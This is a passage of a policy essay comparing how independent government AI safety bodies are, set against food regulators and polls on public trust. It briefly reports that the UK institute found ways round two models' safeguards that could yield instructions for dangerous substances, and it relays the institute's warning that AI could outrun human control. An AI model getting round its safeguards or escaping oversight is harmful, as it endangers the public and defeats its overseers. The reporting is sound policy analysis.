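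British survey questions about official statistics are more directly relevant to whether independence earns trust. In a government survey in the mid-2000s, only 17 per cent of people agreed that official figures were produced without political interference. Parliament responded by passing the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The Act created the UK Statistics Authority, a non-ministerial department that oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and publicly rebukes ministers who misuse figures.

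In surveys by the National Centre for Social Research since then, around seven in ten people with an opinion have agreed that ONS statistics are free from political interference. The apparent improvement is weak evidence that the Act worked, because the two results are not comparable. The later figure covers only the ONS and leaves out people who answered "don't know", while the earlier question was about official figures in general, including those that ministers like to quote. Some of the improvement may be real, but nobody can say how much.

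The later surveys are more useful for comparing two beliefs held at the same time. Nearly nine in ten people with an opinion trust ONS statistics, clearly more than believe the statistics are free from interference. Some people apparently suspect that politicians meddle and trust the numbers anyway. The Food Standards Agency had a much wider gap of the same kind in 2002.

### Whom people want to oversee AI

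Polls about AI show strong support for independent oversight, at least when the question mentions no drawbacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for a report published in March 2025. Among respondents, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey, and 88 per cent thought it important that "the government or regulators" could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

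That wording puts ministers and regulators in the same answer, so it doesn't show which of them people prefer. Polling published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2025 found that 89 per cent supported an independent regulator for AI with enforcement powers. This is closer to a test of support for independence, but a respondent who cared only about enforcement would also have said yes. A better question would ask people to choose between a regulator under a minister and one with the same powers outside a minister's control, and would mention that voters cannot remove the second.

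In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more trusting (54 per cent) than Democrats (36 per cent). Gallup found in the same year that 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, a larger share than wanted the government to do so.

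People who want an independent regulator won't necessarily believe what it says. Most respondents to these polls were imagining a body that did not yet exist, and could assume it would agree with them. The CDC's experience suggests that many would reconsider after the regulator's first unwelcome decision.

### Trust that a body has not earned

The public can also believe a body is more independent than it is, so a minister might win more confidence in the same decisions just by creating a separate body with a friendly chair. The experiments give this worry some support. Participants in the study of aged meat did not penalise an agency that had openly agreed to compromise its science, so they would be unlikely to penalise one that did so discreetly.

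A kind message can help as well. After participants had answered once, Mazepus and Rimkutė showed them all a statement in which the authority expressed care for consumers and their families, then asked the same questions again. Among those who had read that the authority resisted pressure and had foreign endorsements, the average score rose from 4.32 to 4.49, although the statement contained no new information about whether the advice was sound. The rise is small, and some of it may come from asking people twice, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the statement.

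People may even accept weak oversight of a public body if they think badly enough of the government. *Differential public support and the independence of anticorruption agencies* examines opinion surveys from 1992 to 2019 about Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption. Trust in the commission depended strongly on how effective people thought it was. People were also willing to tolerate abuses of power and weak oversight at the commission when they thought the government lacked integrity. This made it harder to take away the commission's independence or correct its mistakes.

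Public trust in a regulator may not last if the regulator has not earned it. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, an earlier experiment by Rimkutė and Mazepus with 1,606 Dutch participants, found that a bad reputation significantly reduced an agency's legitimacy, while a good one added little. A regulator that only pretends to be independent can therefore lose much of its legitimacy if this is discovered, and the public may also distrust an honest successor. Public anger over BSE in 1996 owed much to years of confident statements that beef was safe.

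### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and that the hard part is telling them apart. She therefore sees no sense in aiming for more trust in general. On this view, a rise in a regulator's trust score is good only if the regulator is trustworthy.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a food agency issues 100 reassurances, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. In one country people believe all of them. In another they believe 80 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. A pollster would find trust of 100 per cent in the first country and 82 per cent in the second. The second country suffers 10 needless worries but escapes 8 false reassurances. If a false reassurance costs $c_f$ and a needless worry costs $c_n$, it is better off whenever

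$$8c_f > 10c_n,$$

or when a false reassurance is more than 1.25 times as costly as a needless worry. For a disease like BSE it is vastly more costly. For vaccines the sums can go the other way, because needless worry about a safe vaccine also kills people. Well-placed trust therefore does not mean doubting everything a little more.

Independence on its own is a poor guide to whether to believe what a public body publishes. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended its main unemployment estimates because too few households were answering the survey behind them. No minister had interfered, so someone who trusted the figures only because the ONS was independent would have missed the problem.

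In American polling in spring 2026, 34 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans trusted the same CDC recommendations. People can reasonably differ over how much risk to accept, but a vaccine's rate of side effects does not depend on how they vote. At least one group must be misjudging the CDC's science, and a campaign to raise average trust would not help either group find out whether it is mistaken.

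Evidence that outsiders can use to judge a regulator would help it earn trust. The regulator can publish its advice before ministers respond to it, and keep a public list of its past judgements, noting which turned out to be wrong. Few people will read the list, but journalists and rival scientists will, and others can rely on their assessments. This suits people with critical trust, who are willing to rely on a regulator but expect somebody to be checking it.

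The Food Standards Agency already surveys people on how much they know about it, so it could report whether those who know a lot trust it more than those who know a little. It could also ask whether people think ministers can overrule its advice on new foods. Ministers do have that power, so anyone who trusts the agency because they think its advice is final is mistaken.

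## Where government AI safety bodies sit today

Polls suggest that most people want independent experts to test AI. The bodies that test AI for governments today are mostly units inside a department, usually one that also promotes AI. Few have any legal power over the companies whose products they test. These bodies concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, make these models.

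### The UK institute and its access to models

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models. That November, as Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

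The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the jobs of testing models, doing safety research and helping governments, companies and academics share information. It promised tests "independent of commercial pressures", which means independence from industry rather than from ministers. AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers also hoped that more people in Britain would use AI if it were safer.

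AISI is a unit in a government department, the legal form that ministers can most easily change or close. It has a chair but, unlike the Food Standards Agency, no statutory board.

AISI is well funded for its size. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, and puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. Some of these staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, and many took a pay cut. They understand the models far better than most officials could, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to those companies. Strict non-disclosure agreements stop them from discussing their work in public. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a test can reveal how to make a weapon, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how frank AISI has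 been.

People also leave government for AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In the letter, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA is separate from AISI, but both depend on a small group of people whom the companies also want to hire.

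AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models, despite the agreement reached at Bletchley Park (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued the same year that statutory powers should replace the voluntary system. Access later improved without such powers. By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

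A developer that cooperates with testing can still ignore the results. In a June 2026 House of Lords exchange, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and the peer complained that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws before launch, but AISI had no power to make it do so.

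Voluntary access also gives AISI a reason to soften its findings, since a company that dislikes one report can refuse to share its next model. There is no public sign that AISI has done so, though outsiders might not be able to tell if it had.

### The promise of a law

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In November 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a *Financial Times* conference that a new law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, so that AISI could act in the interests of British citizens.

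In a response to MPs, the government likewise promised a consultation and a statutory footing for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing and arm's-length status are separate protections. Parliament could write AISI's duties into law but leave a minister in charge of it and give it no power over companies.

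Kyle soon used the control over AISI that he had promised to give up. On 14 February 2025 he announced at the Munich Security Conference that AISI would become the AI Security Institute. On 24 February Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its essential remit, which was serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Onwurah the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and had launched a team there to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

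AISI also dropped "public accountability" from its website as a reason for testing models and wrote instead of keeping the public "safe and secure", according to a Politico report quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Transformer welcomed the change as a return to focusing on catastrophic risks, though it thought the main motive was to please the new Trump administration. Hogarth said AISI would still take seriously the risk of people losing control of AI.

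The narrower remit may well have been an improvement, since a small team cannot study everything. But Kyle could impose it without a vote or consultation. A statute might not have stopped him, because in 2010 ministers removed nutrition from the Food Standards Agency's work in England without a new Act. But with one, AISI's leaders would have had some legal duties to cite if they disagreed.

On the day that Kyle announced the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. His department now included the team that tested Anthropic's models and was also a prospective customer. A customer has good reason to test what it buys, but an alarming result would also have been awkward for a minister who had just announced the partnership.

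Around the same time, Kyle was still saying that he would make the voluntary agreements compulsory and that he expected no objection from Donald Trump, but no such law followed. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, part of this reply appears word for word as the government's answer to a question about when it would publish its consultation. In October Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer to a question about binding regulatory functions and made no commitment. By December an MP was lamenting that there would be no AI bill in that session (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

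### Moving to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham abolished the science department (DSIT) in July 2026, soon after he became prime minister. Policy on regulating AI went to the enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI's website still described it as a directorate of the abolished department, but the government's own account of the changes confirms that it moved to the Cabinet Office.

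Hogarth, who still chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI is particularly at risk because its specialists could earn more elsewhere. But the move also brought AISI closer to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

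The new arrangement has a conflict of interest because the Cabinet Office wants officials across government to use more AI. If AISI found that a model was prone to leaking confidential files just as thousands of civil servants were starting to use it, the people responsible for the rollout, who would work for the same department as AISI, would prefer a milder finding. Ministers could also decide when to release AISI's advice. There is no evidence that anyone in the department edits AISI's findings.

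Some people also work both at AISI and as government advisers. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), the second job included helping the UK to "unlock the benefits" of AI. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce drives the government's overall AI strategy, including its plans for growth. Involving a safety specialist probably improves that strategy, but it also makes it harder for AISI to criticise the strategy as an outsider.

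Kyle's pledge has lapsed in practice, though ministers do not seem to have formally withdrawn it. In October 2026 Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that he had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Five days later the government said it wanted fewer arm's-length bodies, which makes a new one less likely.

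### Parliament asks for a meeting

In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), AISI took almost two months to respond and then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. He copied the letter to Narayan.

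Nothing in Byrne's letter suggests that ministers told AISI to avoid the committee. The request arrived the month AISI changed departments, and AISI, a small organisation, may simply have mishandled it. Later in September, de Zoete did answer the committee in writing about AISI's access to models.

The delay is better evidence about accountability than about independence. Ministers answer to Parliament for units in their departments, so the law does not require AISI to lay its own annual report before MPs. The reorganisation also made it unclear which committee should supervise AISI. Byrne's committee examines the business department, but AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office, and Onwurah's committee had examined the department that no longer existed. An arm's-length body can also ignore MPs, but a founding law could require its leaders to report to them.

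### Models withheld and returned

Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told Byrne that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But a government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* said that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

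On 22 September both companies launched more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked them to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

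Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* also reports that AISI had resumed testing, and directly attributes the interruption to the Trump administration.

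If Politico's report is right, a foreign government interrupted AISI's main work by making a request to two companies. Kyle's arm's-length body would have been just as vulnerable, because separation from British ministers does not secure access to American models. A British law requiring testing before release might have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House. But they might instead have complied with the White House and released their models later in Britain.

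Being part of the government may even have helped AISI here. Narayan attributed his confidence in future access to conversations between the UK and the United States, and a minister can raise access with Washington more easily than the head of a separate agency can. But access then becomes part of a wider diplomatic relationship, and a minister negotiating over trade or defence might prefer AISI not to publish something that embarrassed an American company.

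### The letter of 29 November

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that AISI had written to him about the growing risks of AI. AISI's directors wrote that, although they remained highly uncertain, AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them on the current course. They said existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a further warning that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

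The letter was dated 29 November and became public the next afternoon. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham had asked AISI to publish it. The government's website lists the letter as a publication of the Prime Minister's Office (AI Security Institute, 2026). It also appeared on AISI's own site the same day, under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

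AISI gave the prime minister an alarming warning seven weeks after regaining access to American models. The warning was unlikely to please the White House. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The letter is therefore some evidence that AISI does not adjust its advice to suit foreign governments or the companies it depends on.

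The letter is much weaker evidence of independence from British ministers, because a warning from respected scientists helped Burnham's case. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027, and he has given AISI the job of publishing proposed international standards beforehand. A letter saying that the civil service was adopting AI too quickly would be a harder test of independence.

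AISI regularly publishes research, such as a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Advice to ministers is more sensitive, and the public saw this letter because the prime minister asked for its release. The Food Standards Agency could have published similar advice on its own authority. Nobody outside government can tell whether AISI has sent earlier warnings that ministers kept private.

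### Comparing parent departments

The other bodies compared here also belong to institutions that promote AI:

| Body | Where it sits | How its parent promotes AI | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Leads AI strategy and public-sector adoption | None |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department | Promotes exports of American AI | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Funds AI research and computing centres | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and fine companies, acting as the Commission |
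| Japan AI Safety Institute | An agency under the industry ministry | Supports companies developing Japanese models | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation and industry department | Supports AI companies and computing capacity | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry and science department | Leads a national plan that includes growing the AI industry | None |

In each case, the shared parent means that a minister or commissioner responsible for the success of AI also has some authority over the people looking for its dangers. This does not prove that anyone has distorted a finding.

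### CAISI and the White House

Joe Biden's administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

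The Commerce Department openly promotes AI. In March 2026 it opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to help American companies sell AI abroad, and it later gave the center the task of connecting them with federal agencies, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* reports. NIST's priorities have moved in the same direction. It dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium through which it works with industry and added AI adoption to the group's goals, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

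CAISI gets access to models much as AISI does. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the directives of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the president's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it could test them thoroughly.

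CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason and that the head of NIST became acting director. To an outsider, two short terms in one year look bad for CAISI's independence, although only the first is known to have ended in dismissal.

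CAISI has also become more secretive. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, Congress began asking why. An unflattering assessment could have upset an American company whose products the department was helping to sell abroad, but it could also have revealed weaknesses to hostile governments. The administration has not given its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered.

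In October the administration reportedly planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It also reports that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If Politico's report is also right, Cairncross's office asked companies to keep models from the British testers months after Lutnick invited him to help run their American counterpart.

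The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but reports critics' fears that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others told the AP the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money. It needs both, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's.

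The case for moving CAISI closer to the White House has some merit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and CAISI had tested at least one of the models days before. Yet its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers. A testing body with no legal powers needs someone powerful to listen to it. AISI's links to the prime minister may explain why it has had more influence in the UK. But influence that comes from personal access can disappear when an adviser brings bad news, and CAISI's staff have no legal right to publish it themselves.

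### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 within the directorate-general responsible for digital policy. The office helps to enforce the EU's AI Act and also promotes AI. It has had a unit for AI safety and another for innovation, while the wider directorate-general funds research and shared computing centres for European companies. The conflict between enforcing and promoting therefore arises within a single office, whereas in the UK the people promoting AI work in a different part of the department from AISI.

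The office has much stronger powers than its counterparts. Since August 2026 the process for investigating a general-purpose model under the AI Act has worked roughly as follows:

1. The Commission can require the developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access.
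3. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

An American developer would risk a large fine if it denied the AI Office access, but it could turn AISI away without breaking British law. The White House could still press a company to refuse the AI Office, but the company would have to weigh that pressure against losing European sales.

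These powers belong to the Commission as a whole. The Act defines the AI Office as one of the Commission's functions, so the office has no separate legal existence and no board of its own. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the office is more independent of any one country's ministers than AISI is of Britain's, but it is not independent of the commissioners. The Commission also negotiates trade deals for the EU, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Commissioners deciding whether to fine an American company will have the tariff threat in mind, whatever the office's engineers have found.

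The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms, but they must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and not take instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

An alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI gives the European Commission grounds to investigate but does not require it to. The Commission also decides whether to reappoint the panel's members, which may discourage them from issuing inconvenient alerts. But the panel can raise a concern without being asked by the Commission, and neither AISI nor CAISI has an outside group with that legal right.

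### Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI promoted nuclear power while housing the nuclear safety agency that failed before the Fukushima accident. It now helps companies develop Japanese AI models, partly by paying for computing power.

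The parallel is limited because Japan's nuclear agency could order a power company to make a plant safer and didn't, whereas the AI institute mainly studies risks and writes guidance. Several other ministries take part in the institute's work, so METI does not control it alone. But if Japan later gave the institute power over developers without moving it out of METI, the ministry would again both promote an industry and regulate its safety.

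Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, with C$50 million over five years. The department also funds AI companies and computing capacity. CIFAR, a research charity, runs part of the institute's research programme, which puts some distance between the department and the science. Academics there can choose questions that officials might not. The arrangement covers only research and does not give CIFAR a right to inspect companies' unreleased models.

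Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and put it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government's national AI plan, published a week later, made the department responsible for both attracting AI investment and keeping Australians safe from AI. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a deeper partnership with the new body. Sharing methods should help Australia test models with a small staff, but Britain cannot give it access to a model that an American company has declined to share.

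## Choosing a structure for an AI safety body

Most proposals for new AI safety bodies focus on one weakness of the existing ones. British proposals would give testers more independence from ministers, and bills in the US Congress would give them power over developers. The industry's proposal would give them a larger and steadier income.

### What carries over from food regulation

The main lessons of BSE also apply to AI. A minister who has promised that AI will bring growth has much the same reason to welcome a reassuring test result as agriculture ministers had with beef. Both fields should benefit from separating the testers from the promoters, letting the testers publish their results and making ministers explain their decisions.

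A food inspector can buy a burger in any shop, but AI testers want to examine a model before it goes on sale, preferably in a version with weaker safeguards, and only the developer can supply such a model. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that government testers could usually only send a model questions and read its answers, without seeing the data behind it. It also warned that small later changes can alter how a model behaves, so the version that testers examine may differ from the one the public gets.

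A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards might help a criminal, whereas food scientists' findings rarely do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It also points out that the people who can test these models increasingly work for private companies.

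Britain can inspect its own slaughterhouses but has no right to enter an AI laboratory in California. It could ban the sale of a dangerous model, as it can refuse a shipment of meat, but a ban would do little about a model that anyone can download.

The science of AI safety testing is also younger than toxicology. Toxicologists can often set a safe daily dose for a chemical, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that testing is not yet good enough to certify a model as safe. A new body should therefore report what it found and how thoroughly it tested, and not issue anything that resembles a pass.

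### A protected unit inside a department

The easiest option is to leave AISI where it is and protect its judgement. Ministers could publish a charter promising never to instruct it on its findings and allowing its directors to publish them. Parliament could go further by passing a one-clause law like the one that protects Germany's food risk institute. A charter would take only weeks, and AISI would keep its staff, its security clearances and its access to the prime minister. A columnist in Mint already presents AISI as the watchdog that American technology leaders say they want, citing its lack of commercial conflicts and its distance from Silicon Valley.

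The minister who signs a charter can withdraw it. Plans for independence can also fall through. *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and charities, says that the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, and that this made it less effective.

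In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them (Narayan, 2026). The comparison helps the other side of the argument, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI's testers have the expertise Narayan praised but still need an invitation.

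### A British body created by law

The Tony Blair Institute paper recommends making AISI a statutory arm's-length body without regulatory powers. AISI would develop tests, promote common standards and share what it learned with existing regulators and the public. The paper suggests modelling it on the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' records. The guardian is independent of the health department by law but leaves enforcement to the data protection regulator.

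The paper's main argument against giving AISI regulatory powers is that companies cooperate with a technical body they trust, and would be more guarded with one that could punish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute disagrees, and wants AISI to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block the release of unsafe products. In its view, testing without those powers is like testing a new drug to the manufacturer's own standards with no regulator able to refuse approval.

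The choice between a voluntary body and one with legal powers depends on whether developers reveal more to a body they trust or to one that can compel them. Voluntary cooperation has produced a lot of useful testing, but it broke down after the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models. More trust in AISI could not have prevented that, though a legal power to demand access might have helped. Parliament could grant this power without adding one to punish companies for what AISI finds, and leave decisions about release to ministers.

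Some of AISI's supporters would also give it a new conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British AI-testing companies win contracts at home and abroad, and they cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could reasonably publish free testing tools that those companies use. If it were also responsible for the industry's growth, it would have a reason to overlook poor work by British testers. They sensibly advise it against leading the government's own use of AI, though.

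### A regulator in the US Commerce Department

Three bills before Congress or in preparation would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell AI abroad. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
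| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Conditions for release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Government approval in advance | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

These bills would give a public body real power over the companies that build the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models improve and require that people stay in charge of AI research. Its sponsors promise strong oversight and due process for the companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

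The main objection is to the Commerce Department itself, which has already shown how it might use such powers. In June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models. Six days later, four members of Congress asked for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). If a secretary can restrict a model without stating a standard, the secretary can also choose not to restrict a more dangerous one.

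The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, is an example of a bill drafted with little thought for the regulator itself. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale, but the July bill gave the new office no budget and no power to exceed that scale. The bill's one idea worth copying, described in another post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, was a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the private testers were still independent of the developers.

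Other members of Congress propose using departments with less interest in selling AI. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes systems that a company has not offered to others and incidents during structured tests, even though the breach that preceded the bill began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

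Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency test AI models, because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. His bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, allows 30 days for a review and a possible 30 more. If the government misses the deadline, the company may release its model. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also lets an administration allow the release of a dangerous model without declaring it safe.

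None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they have not agreed on the core of a bill, and President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

### An American commission

Sunstein prefers a five-member commission, which would bring more points of view to each decision than a single head would and, in principle, face less political pressure. It could demand reports from companies, write rules, fine offenders and issue emergency orders, subject to review by the courts. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of opening, in a public version and a classified one for officials. He leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether companies should pay for it.

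Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a president could probably dismiss all five members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, raises this objection to every proposed federal AI regulator, because each would ultimately depend on an official whom the president can fire.

A commission would still keep some of its value. Five people would know about each finding, and a member who disagreed could say so publicly before the president reacted. Congress could also involve people whom the president cannot dismiss. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposed licensing authority that would take advice from a council of state attorneys general from both parties. The attorneys general could not overrule the authority, but they could tell their own voters if it ignored their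 advice.

### An industry-funded body

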